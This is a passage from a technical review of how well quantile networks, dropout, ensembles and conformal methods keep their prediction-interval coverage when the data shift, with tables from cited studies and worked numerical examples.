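The quantile intervals cover 84% of outcomes on average, about 6 points below the nominal level. Their coverage is worst on the weather data, which come only from 2020. Seasonal differences may explain this, because splitting one year chronologically means the network is tested on months it wasn't trained on.

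Coverage varies much more between series than between datasets. With iTransformer on PEMS07, the quantile intervals cover 87.5% of all outcomes but only 6.5% of those at one sensor. A sensor fault or a change to the road could explain this, or the interval may have been wrong for that sensor from the start, because a network trained on many sensors can fit an unusual one badly. The lowest coverage at any sensor also depends heavily on the forecaster. With SOFTS, overall coverage on PEMS07 is almost the same, at 88.2%, but the lowest coverage at any sensor is 66.6%.

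### The same forecasts after calibration

Huang and Qiu also calibrated intervals on validation data kept out of training. The table shows split conformal prediction ("fixed", because its width stays the same throughout the test), CQR and their own method ("updated"). Their method uses a small network to predict the size of the error from the forecaster's internal features, and widens or narrows the interval as outcomes arrive during the test. Coverage is in per cent, and widths are comparable within a row.

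| Dataset | Fixed conformal | Fixed, lowest series | CQR | Updated | Updated, lowest series | Width, raw quantile | Width, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 94 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| Electricity use | 86 | 34 | 88 | 89 | 85 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Solar power | 87 | 84 | 87 | 90 | 89 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Road occupancy | 88 | 56 | 88 | 89 | 79 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| ETTh1 | 94 | 87 | 96 | 89 | 88 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
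| ETTh2 | 91 | 84 | 92 | 87 | 84 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| ETTm1 | 93 | 88 | 93 | 89 | 88 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| ETTm2 | 88 | 83 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| PEMS03 | 85 | 47 | 86 | 89 | 82 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| PEMS04 | 89 | 72 | 89 | 89 | 82 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| PEMS07 | 90 | 28 | 91 | 90 | 81 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| PEMS08 | 89 | 72 | 88 | 89 | 78 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

Averaged over the datasets, all three methods cover between 89% and 90%. This doesn't fit well with Huang and Qiu's explanation that distribution shift caused the low coverage of the raw quantile intervals. If errors had generally grown between the validation and test periods, the fixed conformal intervals should have undercovered too. They did on some datasets, such as PEMS03, but errors seem to have shrunk on others. On ETTh1, the fixed intervals covered 94% and were 2.54 wide, compared with 1.68 for the updated ones. The raw quantile intervals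 were therefore probably already too narrow in the validation period, either because the networks overfitted or because the data had changed between training and validation.

Another of Huang and Qiu's experiments suggests overfitting. When they switched off the updates in their own method, so that the small network alone set the interval widths, average coverage fell to 84%. That is 5 points below fixed conformal, which used the same forecasters, validation data and test data, so the difference must come from the learned widths. Huang and Qiu held out a random fifth of the validation examples to decide when to stop training the network. Neighbouring examples in a time series overlap almost completely, so this check can easily miss overfitting. Unfamiliar inputs in the test period may also have made the network's intervals too narrow, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

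Calibrating once does little to improve coverage for individual series. In the series with the lowest coverage, fixed conformal intervals cover only 28% of values in PEMS07 and 34% in the electricity data. The updated intervals, which have a separate correction for each series and forecast step, cover at least 78% in every series. They are on average 18% wider than the raw quantile intervals.

### Where raw intervals held up

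Dropout and ensemble intervals can do much better over time than in these tests if they account for noise in the data. In *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025) forecast hourly German electricity prices for the next day, using networks that output a mean and a variance for each hour. They trained the networks on data ending in November 2022, tuned them on the following year, and tested them on December 2023 to November 2024. The networks were therefore at least a year out of date, although their inputs included the prices of the previous few days.

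The table gives results for 90% intervals, averaged over ten runs.

| Interval | Coverage | Width (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 81.5% | 58.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 85.8% | 62.9 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 87.4% | 61.4 |
| Single network, conformal | 87.9% | 66.7 |
| Ensemble of ten, conformal | 87.7% | 64.0 |
| MC dropout, conformal | 88.2% | 62.9 |

Raw dropout came within a point of its calibrated version, and the conformal versions had the advantage of using recent errors from the test period. The difference between dropout and the ensemble is about as large as the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that dropout is better.

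The shortfall looks more serious at higher nominal levels. A 98% interval should miss 2% of outcomes, but dropout missed 4%, the ensemble 5% and the single network 9%. Someone using these intervals to prepare for rare price spikes would see misses about two to four and a half times as often as expected.

Lebedev and colleagues also tested a simpler, linear model, which they refitted regularly on recent data, and it beat all the networks. With conformal calibration, its intervals covered 91.4% of outcomes with a width of only €52.8, and its average error was about a fifth smaller than the best network's. They did not retrain the networks, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

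Pretrained forecasters also stay close to their nominal coverage on average. These networks learn from a large collection of series and then predict a new series from its recent values, usually without further training. Many output quantiles directly. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces one such model and measures its raw quantiles on 97 forecasting tasks. Pooled over the tasks, the share of outcomes below each of 11 quantiles was within 1.4 percentage points of nominal. The pooled coverage of an interval between two of these quantiles can therefore be off by at most 2.8 points, and the intervals tested covered slightly too little.

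*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tests another pretrained model, Chronos-2, whose 80% intervals covered 78.3% of electricity prices after some postprocessing. In the paper that describes the model, *Chronos-2* (2026), Chronos-2 was the best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons with similar forecasters, on intervals from 90% to 98%. This ranking doesn't show how close its coverage was to nominal.

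Average coverage can be good even when coverage is far off for some forecasts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared 14 pretrained forecasters and found that coverage varied with the horizon and, even more, with the predicted value. Overall, 90% of outcomes can fall below a model's 90% quantile even if the share is too low when the model predicts high values and too high when it predicts low ones.

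The choice of groups matters in such a check. In the electricity study, the 80% intervals from a tree-based model covered 81% of all prices, but only 64% of prices below 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour. Even a perfect forecaster would tend to undercover in this group, because selecting unusually low outcomes also selects those that fell below their intervals. Grouping by predicted value avoids this problem because the prediction is fixed before the outcome is known.

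### Sudden drops, seasons and runs of misses

A regime change causes a sudden drop in coverage. *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (2025) forecast electricity prices with a neural process, another type of network that outputs a distribution. Its coverage fell to 58% in 2022 because the errors had grown while the intervals were about as wide as in a better year.

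An epidemic wave can change the data distribution twice within months. Li and Rodríguez tested conformal methods on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season, with only the ten weeks before the season as training data. Admissions rose rapidly and then fell, and calibration was hardest near the start and the end. Their own method adapted quickly, but the others still had high calibration errors in week 10.

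Slow decay, the pattern expected from an ageing sensor or a gradual trend, is harder to find in these studies. On the Italian air sensor, for example, Lawal and colleagues found that coverage dropped in the first month and then stayed roughly level. A decline within one year can also be seasonal. *OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) forecast fine-particle concentrations at 37 stations in Delhi. A fixed 90% conformal interval, calibrated on the first half of 2023, covered 76% of outcomes in the second half and 50% in the last third of the test.

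These two figures imply about 89% coverage before the last third, so the intervals worked until the polluted season arrived. The forecast errors also fit a seasonal cause. In a separate run, the average error was 57 µg/m³ in January, 11 in July and August, 30 in October and 70 in November. If the model's age were the only cause, the January error would not have been so large. If the season is the cause, coverage should rise in spring and drop again the next autumn, but a single test year can't confirm that. Intervals that adjusted to new outcomes covered 89% overall but were almost twice as wide on average.

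Misses also come in runs, even when long-run coverage is close to nominal. Huang and Qiu calculated the coverage of their updated intervals in windows of 100 consecutive steps. With iTransformer, coverage in these windows differed from 90% by an average of 7.5 percentage points across the datasets. If outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 2.4 points in windows of 100 steps, and about 7 points in windows of only ten.

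Runs of misses like these make coverage harder to measure. If 100 consecutive forecasts carry about as much information as ten independent ones, coverage measured on 1,000 consecutive forecasts has a standard error of 3 percentage points instead of 1. A measured coverage of 86% would then be compatible with a true coverage of 90%. Runs can also harm users. A city that warns residents when the upper end of the interval crosses a pollution limit can cope with an occasional missed hour, but a run of misses could leave residents without a warning for a whole week of smog.

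## Why do the three methods not widen their intervals enough?

In the engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, the intervals under hard shift were far too narrow for the errors. When errors are normal with a mean of zero, a 95% interval must be 3.92 times as wide as the root-mean-square error. The table applies this factor to the average errors. All figures are percentages of the target's range, averaged over the seven datasets.

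| Method | Error | Width needed for 95% coverage | Actual width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 39 | 153 | 27 |
| MC dropout | 23 | 90 | 31 |
| Deep ensemble | 36 | 142 | 41 |

The datasets with the largest errors count heavily in these averages, so the gap on a typical dataset is smaller. Still, each method computes its interval width from something that does not necessarily grow with the error. The quantile network uses the noise in the training data, dropout uses the size of the values inside the network, and the ensemble uses the disagreement between its networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

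### Quantile regression extrapolates the noise

A quantile network has no term for uncertainty about the function, and the pinball loss doesn't constrain the curves L and U where there are no data, in the city's case below 15 °C. The shape of the curves there depends on the form of the network. Most networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and far enough outside the data each curve continues along its last piece.

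Suppose that signal and humidity stay fixed, the interval at 15 °C is [22, 38], and both curves are straight below 15 °C. The width then changes by the same amount with each degree of cooling. For the last column, suppose also that the true concentrations at 0 °C have a mean 10 above the centre of the interval and a standard deviation of 5.

| Curves towards the cold | Width at 15 °C | Width at 0 °C | Width at −10 °C | Coverage at 0 °C |
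|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converge by 0.8 per degree | 16 | 4 | curves have crossed | 5% |
| Stay parallel | 16 | 16 | 16 | 34% |
| Diverge by 0.8 per degree | 16 | 28 | 36 | 79% |

The interval's centre has the same error in every row, but coverage ranges from 5% to 79%. The slopes of the quantile curves depend on how the noise varied among the coolest summer hours, and there are few of those. If steadier air made the noise smaller on cool evenings than on warm afternoons, the curves would converge as the temperature falls. The intervals would then be narrowest in January, when the inputs are farthest from the network's training data.

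*Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024) measures how the predicted spread and the error change under two real shifts. In one test, networks trained on data from one weather station predicted temperatures at another station several years later. In the other, networks trained on red wines predicted the quality of white wines. In the table, "spread" is the square root of the average predicted variance, and "error" is the root-mean-square error.

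| Data | Method | Spread, familiar data | Spread, new data | Error, familiar data | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Quantile network | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weather | MC dropout | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Weather | Ensemble | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Wine | Quantile network | 1.64 | 1.99 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Wine | MC dropout | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Wine | Ensemble | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

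The quantile network's spread stayed the same at the new weather station, although its error rose by half. On the white wines, its spread grew by a fifth, so its quantile curves probably moved apart. The dropout and ensemble intervals didn't widen in either test.

Dropout's calibration error nevertheless fell from 0.81 to 0.32 at the new weather station, because its intervals had been too wide at the old station and its prediction errors grew to match them. A method can therefore look robust in a benchmark without responding to the shift.

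### Dropout measures the size of the values in the network

For a single layer, the scatter of the dropout outputs has an exact formula. Let the output be Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ are the layer's inputs and wᵢ its weights. On each pass, dropout sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps the average output unchanged. (In the formula for v in the first section, p was the probability of keeping a unit.) Each term is then wᵢxᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its variance is

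(wᵢxᵢ)²/(1 − p) − (wᵢxᵢ)² = p/(1 − p) × (wᵢxᵢ)².

Dropout treats each input independently, so the variances add up:

variance of the output = p/(1 − p) × Σ (wᵢxᵢ)².

The formula contains the new input, the weights and the dropout rate. The training inputs affect it only through the weights, and it doesn't include the distance between the new input and the training data. Doubling every xᵢ doubles the standard deviation, whether or not the training data contained such large values. With a single input, the standard deviation is zero at x = 0, even if the nearest training example is far away.

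In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a known curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, none of them between −0.5 and 0.5. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with weights sampled from the posterior both gave wider intervals in this gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had about the same width everywhere, and were sometimes narrower away from the data than among them. The dropout networks had several layers with constant terms, so the scatter of their predictions didn't fall to zero in the gap. In two dimensions, a dropout network trained on 10,000 points around a circular hole had the same variance inside the hole as outside, although its errors inside were large. These networks were small and used a dropout rate of 0.15, so other settings might give somewhat different results.

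The review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) lists two further problems: dropout uncertainty can increase for inputs of large magnitude, and its scale can vary between datasets. The formula explains both, and may also explain why dropout covered more than the other two neural methods under hard shift in the engineering benchmark. Lawal and colleagues rescaled all inputs to a mean of zero, and most of their hard shifts moved one input to unusually high values. In a ReLU network, large inputs tend to produce large values in the hidden layers, which increase the scatter of the dropout predictions. Dropout would not have this advantage if the shift moved the inputs into a gap in the training data near the mean.

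Other networks use tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. If dropout acts on the last hidden layer, the variance can't exceed p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ², however far the input is from the training data. In a simple test in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) trained tanh networks on 50 inputs centred on 7 and predicted outcomes for 50 inputs centred on 11, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% dropout band fitted the data around 7 but stayed too narrow as the inputs moved away.

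Their remedy uses inputs from the new conditions, without outcomes. A second network sets the dropout rate for each input, and the training loss is lower when the output variance is large on new inputs and small on old ones. In the same test, the band then widened away from the training data. But the amount of widening is learned from telling old inputs from new ones and doesn't depend on the size of the errors on the new inputs, so the band is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage.

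### A fixed dropout rate ignores the amount of data, and a learned one can vanish

Model uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow, but the dropout formula doesn't contain the number of examples. Suppose y = 2x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the inputs have a typical size of 1. Ordinary regression then estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.1 from 100 examples and 0.01 from 10,000.

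Training the same one-weight model with dropout minimises, on average over the random masks,

(y − wx)² + p/(1 − p) × w²x².

With plenty of data, the best weight is (1 − p) × 2, which is 1.8 at p = 0.1. The standard deviation of the dropout outputs at x = 1 is then 1.8 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.6, and adding more examples does not change it.

In a larger network, the scatter also depends on how many units contribute to the prediction. Suppose the last layer predicts a concentration of 30 at p = 0.1. The standard deviation is 10 if a single unit contributes all 30, and 1 if 100 units contribute 0.3 each. The two networks make the same prediction and may have been trained on the same data, but one interval is ten times as wide as the other.

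The user therefore has to tune the dropout rate for each layer, dataset and amount of data (*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, 2025). Concrete Dropout does this automatically by learning each layer's rate during training.

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tested Concrete Dropout on a simulated pendulum. The networks predicted the gravitational acceleration g from the pendulum's length, mass and angle, and ten noisy measurements of its period. The 90,000 training examples had lengths of 0.2 to 0.8 m and g between 5 and 15 m/s². With so much data for a simple task, model uncertainty within this range was very small, and the learned dropout rates fell below 10⁻⁴ in every layer.

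The network had three hidden layers of 100 units. At a dropout rate of 10⁻⁴, a pass switches off 0.03 of these 300 units on average, and there is a 74% chance that ten passes switch off none. All ten outputs are then identical, and the estimated model uncertainty is zero. Caldeira and Nord found zero uncertainty for most inputs, including those far outside the training range. The low rate was reasonable for familiar pendulums, but it did not increase for unfamiliar ones.

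Another test used longer pendulums while keeping g within the trained range. The table shows the area between each method's calibration curve and the ideal line, averaged over six runs. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible value. All the methods predict a noise variance. The Bayesian network learns an approximate distribution for each weight.

| Method | 0.2–0.8 m (trained) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
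|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Dropout | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Bayesian network | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |

These areas can be converted to coverage if the errors are normal and unbiased. If the actual errors are k times as large as stated, the area is 1/2 − (2/π) × arctan(1/k). An area of 0.21 means the errors are about twice as large as stated, so a 90% interval covers about 58% of outcomes. The ensemble's area at the longest lengths corresponds to about 86% coverage.

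### Ensemble members can share an error

The ensemble's good result depended on what Caldeira and Nord changed. When they raised g above 15 m/s² instead, all the methods predicted values near the top of the training range and never above it. If the true value is 20 and every member of an ensemble predicts about 15, their predictions agree closely but are all about 5 too low.

The prediction of ensemble member m is the sum of the true mean, an error b that all members share, and the member's own deviation dₘ. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's removes b, so disagreement between members measures only the deviations. Adding more members to the ensemble averages out the deviations but leaves b unchanged.

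Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions of an ensemble's five members have a standard deviation of 0.5. The total standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, so the 90% interval extends 1.84 either side of the average prediction. If that average is correct, the interval covers 93% of outcomes. If all members share an error that makes the average 2 too low, the interval covers only 44%. To cover 90% with the same centre, the interval would have to extend 3.28 either side, which would require the members' predictions to have a standard deviation of about 1.7.

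Ensemble members tend to make similar errors because they share the same training data, architecture and loss. Lawal and colleagues point out that each ReLU member continues in a straight line outside the data, so the members disagree there only if their lines happen to have different slopes or levels.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that no method of this type can include the shared error in its estimate of model uncertainty. They split a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the models that different training sets and random starts would produce. The method can't measure bias because it doesn't have the truth. The paper adds that the usual estimates also miss part of the variance. The members of a standard deep ensemble have different random starts but the same training set, so their spread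 doesn't show how predictions would vary with the training set.

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where there is a lot. The ensemble's networks smoothed over the oscillations and disagreed little on the left. They also predicted far more noise there than there was, because the variance output learns the average squared error of the predictions, which is the noise variance plus the squared bias.

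This mislabelling does little harm to coverage as long as the data distribution stays the same. In the numerical example, if the shared error of 2 occurred within the training data, the variance output would learn a value of 1 + 4 = 5. The interval would then extend 3.77 either side of the prediction and cover 96% of outcomes. Outside the training data, the variance output has no errors to learn from, so the same bias can reduce coverage to 44%. This may be why the deep ensembles of Lawal and colleagues had good coverage on the random split but not under hard shift.

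### Where ensembles did widen enough

Ensembles don't always fail outside the training range. Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021) tested them on known functions. They compared the networks with a reference method that is given the form of the function and estimates only its coefficients, so its coverage is exactly 95%. They trained the networks on inputs between −4 and 4, repeated the training with fresh noise, and calculated how often the interval contained the true function. Intervals based only on disagreement between ensemble members were appropriate because the target was the noise-free function.

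In the first test, the function was a sum of sine waves. At an input of −5.11, outside the training range, errors grew as the frequency of the waves increased. The predictions of the 120 networks in each ensemble also spread further apart, and the ensemble intervals had coverage close to 95% and sometimes above it. Three versions of dropout, two of which learned the dropout rate, gave intervals that were too narrow at the same input, and their widths hardly changed as the errors grew.

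Ensembles did worse in the other two tests. In one, which used the function 0.5x⁴ − 8x² + 2.5x summed over one or more inputs, all the neural methods had poor coverage at the out-of-range input. In the other, which used a quadratic function of two inputs, an ensemble with each network trained on its own resample of the data had coverage well below 95% outside the training range.

The shapes of the functions may explain the difference. A sum of sine waves stays within fixed limits, so a network's error can't grow without bound. The fourth-power function is −10 at x = −4 and climbs to 100 at x = −5. A network that matched its value and slope exactly at −4 and then continued in a straight line would predict 51.5 at −5. If every ensemble member did this, they would all give the same prediction, which would be 48.5 too low.

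The pendulum results fit this explanation. Ensembles stayed well calibrated for longer pendulums as long as the right answer was within the range they had learned, and failed when g moved outside that range. But Schmähling and colleagues report the sine-wave result for only one out-of-range input, and they used 120 networks, while most people use five or ten. The result shows that disagreement between networks can be large enough, but not how often it is.

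### Would more accurate Bayesian inference help?

Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference, and many researchers interpret ensembles the same way. This approximation may explain the narrow intervals. Djupskås and colleagues' Gaussian process and sampled Bayesian network, which come closer to the exact calculation, did produce wider intervals where data were missing.

However, more accurate inference can make the predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. The resulting Bayesian model average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a normally trained network on ordinary test photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, it classified 44% correctly, while the normal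 network classified 69% correctly.

Izmailov and colleagues trace this to weights that the training data don't determine. Suppose the city's sensor also has a rain gauge, and it didn't rain all summer. The gauge always read zero, so its weight had no effect on any summer prediction. In Bayesian inference, the posterior for this weight is therefore the same as the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. When it rains in winter, each sampled network multiplies the new reading by a random weight. They proved that the same happens for any combination of inputs that was constant during training, even if each input varied on its own.

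In a linear model, these random weights would help coverage. If the prior for the rain weight has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and the gauge now reads 1, the average prediction doesn't change, but the total variance rises from 25 to 50, so the 90% interval widens from ± 8.2 to ± 11.6. In a network with ReLU units, the random weights also move the average prediction, which reduces accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether such a model's intervals would cover more or less.

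Even in the linear case, the extra width comes from the assumed standard deviation of 5, and no summer measurement can show whether 5 is a good choice. The Gaussian processes in the engineering benchmark had the same problem. Their prior is a kernel, an assumption about how smooth the function is and how quickly it can vary. Lawal and colleagues compared a default kernel with the one that did best on data from before the shift. Under hard shift, switching from the default kernel to the other lowered coverage from 100% to 80% on the ship data and raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data.

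The rain gauge example also shows why ensemble intervals can fail to widen. Training often includes weight decay, which pushes unused weights to zero, so the gauge has no effect on any member's predictions. If rain washes particles out of the air and lowers concentrations by 10, all five members predict 10 too much, and their predictions stay close together. Without weight decay, the unused weights would keep their random starting values and the members' predictions would differ in the rain, but the size of the differences would depend on how the engineers set those starting values.

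Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made their Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on most altered images. But at least in a linear model, the prior also removes the extra interval width that would have marked the first rainy hour as unfamiliar.

### The order is better than the scale

An interval that is too narrow can still be useful if it is wider where the error is larger. Lawal and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between interval width and error size within each dataset under hard shift. For the deep ensemble, the median correlation across datasets was 0.65 and the mean was 0.52, although coverage was only 60%. The ensemble's members disagreed more where their errors were larger, but not by enough to widen the intervals sufficiently. The width also includes the predicted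 noise, so disagreement may not account for all of the correlation.

Tree-based quantile methods had median correlations of only 0.22 to 0.23. Split conformal intervals have a constant width, so they can't rank the errors at all.

Bui and Liu's results for images also show predicted spread growing too little to match the error. They trained networks to estimate distances in indoor photographs and tested them on outdoor driving scenes. The ensemble's predicted spread tripled, but its error became 11 times as large. For dropout, the spread doubled and the error grew more than sevenfold.

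The paper's own method should do better in principle, because its uncertainty always increases with the distance between a new input and the training data. This "distance-aware" method compares the features that the network computes, not the raw inputs. It estimates how common such features were in training and increases the predicted variance where they were rare. On the driving scenes, however, its spread grew only 3.6-fold while its error grew tenfold. At the new weather station, its average spread stayed at 0.09 while its error rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Distance awareness guarantees that intervals widen with distance, but not that they widen fast enough. It also can't help if the features at the new station resemble those in training.

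Multiplying the width of every ensemble interval by the same factor could restore average coverage without changing how the intervals rank by width. Lawal and colleagues suggest fitting this factor to outcomes from the new conditions. They did not test whether a factor fitted to data from before the shift would also work.

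## Does calibration on data from before the change hold coverage?

Intervals calibrated on old data keep their coverage if the new errors have about the same distribution as the old ones, but the distribution often changes. In the image benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues, for example, calibrated 90% intervals covered between 55% and 89% of outcomes on the six real datasets with a shift. Two kinds of method are designed to prevent this loss without using new outcomes. One gives more weight to old errors from conditions that resemble the new ones, and the other widens every interval to allow for a stated worst case. Both rely on assumptions that the old data can't confirm, and both can produce infinitely wide intervals.

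### Where the guarantee breaks

The split conformal guarantee holds only if the new error is equally likely to take each rank among the calibration errors. In the earlier example with 19 summer hours, the interval misses when the new error is one of the two largest of the 20 errors, which should happen 10% of the time.

Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation doubles in winter. A winter error then has about a 30% chance of being the largest of the 20 and a 10% chance of being the second largest, so coverage drops to about 61%. A bigger summer calibration set wouldn't help, since coverage would be 59% with a very large one.

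Coverage changes only if the model's errors change, and a change in the inputs may or may not cause that. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, give the example of a model whose error has a size of exactly one for every input. Its calibrated intervals keep their coverage even if the inputs move to a different region. Real models rarely have such uniform errors. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, calibrated 95% intervals around random forests on nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test data towards one end of the inputs' main direction of variation. Coverage frequently fell below 95%, even when the reweighting was slight.

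### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage a change can cost. It uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For conformal intervals,

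coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ.

The user gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets every weight to 1, so w̃ᵢ = 1/(n + 1). The distance dᵢ compares the list of the n calibration errors and the new example's error with the same list after example i and the new example have swapped places. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total-variation distance between the distributions of error i and the new error.

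When the standard deviation doubles, t is 0.32 and dᵢ is at most 0.54. The bound on the loss is then 19/20 × 0.54, or 51 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is 39%, while the true coverage is 61%. Because all the calibration examples here come from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The probability that the new error falls below the cutoff is at most 0.32 lower than it would be for another summer error, so coverage is at least 58%. The bound of Barber and colleagues also applies when the calibration examples come from different distributions.

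The bound shows that any small change in the errors can reduce coverage only slightly. But the engineers can't calculate the bound in advance, because t depends on the distribution of the winter errors. If they had enough winter readings to estimate that distribution, they could count how many fell inside the intervals. The bound also doesn't indicate whether coverage will rise or fall. Barber and colleagues prove a similar limit on overcoverage, and point out that coverage may rise if the noise decreases over time.

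Users can lower the bound by giving less weight to examples they expect are out of date, but they have to fix the weights without looking at the data. If each hour further back gets 1% less weight, and the total-variation distance from the present grows by 0.0005 per hour, the loss of coverage is at most 2 × 0.0005/0.01, or 10 percentage points. Barber and colleagues tried such weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. At a nominal 90%, unweighted intervals covered 85.2% and weighted ones 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the unweighted intervals covered 89.9%. This weighting requires recent outcomes, however, which the city won't have in winter unless it keeps the reference instrument running.

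### New sources, new machines

A steel mill may want to predict the strength of an alloy that differs from those in its data. Volkov and colleagues used conformalized quantile regression (CQR) with boosted trees to make 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel. They report the intervals' coverage on single records held out at random, then on held-out whole grades of steel, whole families of grades and whole data sources. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error of a separate boosted-tree model that predicts a single value.

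| Held out | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) | Error (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 | 114 |
| Grades | 83.1% | 357 | 175 |
| Families | 76.1% | 385 | 218 |
| Sources | 37.6% | 412 | 277 |

On new sources, the error is 2.4 times as large as on the random split, but the intervals are only 9% wider. A rough calculation suggests that the errors on new sources are mostly bias. Unbiased normal errors of the sizes in the table would give coverage of 69% for new grades, 62% for new families and 54% for new sources. Measured coverage is higher than this for grades and families, as expected if a few very large errors raised the average error, but for sources it is only 38%. If the scatter had stayed at 114 MPa and the rest of the error were bias, coverage for sources would be about 34%, close to the measured value. Each source may measure or treat the steel in its own way, which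 would shift all of its values in one direction.

The base model here is boosted trees, which extrapolate poorly, so a neural network might have done better. Calibrated networks can also undercover, though by less in the following example. In *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting*, Abdullah and Faruk (2026) used a recurrent network to forecast the simulated output of a rooftop solar system in Bangladesh. They calibrated on data from September to November, with hours removed to imitate power cuts, and tested on all of December. At a nominal 90%, CQR covered 84.2%, but it covered 94.3% when the network had first been trained on Australian solar data.

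Abdullah and Faruk attribute the low coverage to the afternoon hours missing from the calibration set. Their hourly results don't fit this explanation well, because coverage was 100% at 1 and 2 p.m. and below target early in the morning. The change of season may have contributed.

Coverage can also vary widely between new groups. Volkov and colleagues simulated data with twelve groups and fitted a linear model. Coverage averaged 90.6% when they held out random observations and 54.3% when they held out two random groups. The standard deviation between repetitions was 2 percentage points in the first case and 28.5 in the second. Good coverage on one new group is therefore weak evidence of good coverage on the next.

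The coverage guarantee can fail even when conditions stay the same if the calibration set contains the wrong units. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal prediction and CQR on random rows instead of whole jet engines, both methods lost coverage on new engines, because rows from engines used in training are not exchangeable with rows from new ones. Coverage of conformal intervals around a Gaussian process fell for the same reason, from 96% to 91% overall and from 91% to 80% in the worst band of remaining life. To predict for fifty new sensors, the city should therefore calibrate on sensors it left out of training. The number of these sensors then matters more than the number of hours each recorded.

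### Giving more weight to relevant errors

If only the distribution of the inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration errors can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction. The weight of an input x is the density ratio

w(x) = (how common x is in the new data) / (how common x is in the calibration data).

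For example, suppose humid hours make up 20% of summer and 60% of winter. A humid hour then has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a dry hour 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Suppose also that four of the 19 calibration hours were humid, with errors of 2.6, 6.0, 7.9 and 11.5. The calibration weights add up to 15 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 = 19.5.

The new hour also has a weight. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The cutoff Q is the smallest error for which the hours with errors of Q or less have at least 90% of the total weight.

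- If the new hour is dry, the total weight is 20 and Q needs 18. The errors up to 7.9 hold 16.5, and those up to 11.5 hold 19.5, so Q is 11.5.
- If the new hour is humid, the total weight is 22.5 and Q needs 20.25. All 19 errors together hold only 19.5, so the interval is infinite.

An interval is infinite whenever the new input's weight is more than a share α of the total. In this example, ten times as many calibration hours in the same proportions would make the interval finite, because the humid hour's weight would then be only 3/198, or 1.5%, of the total.

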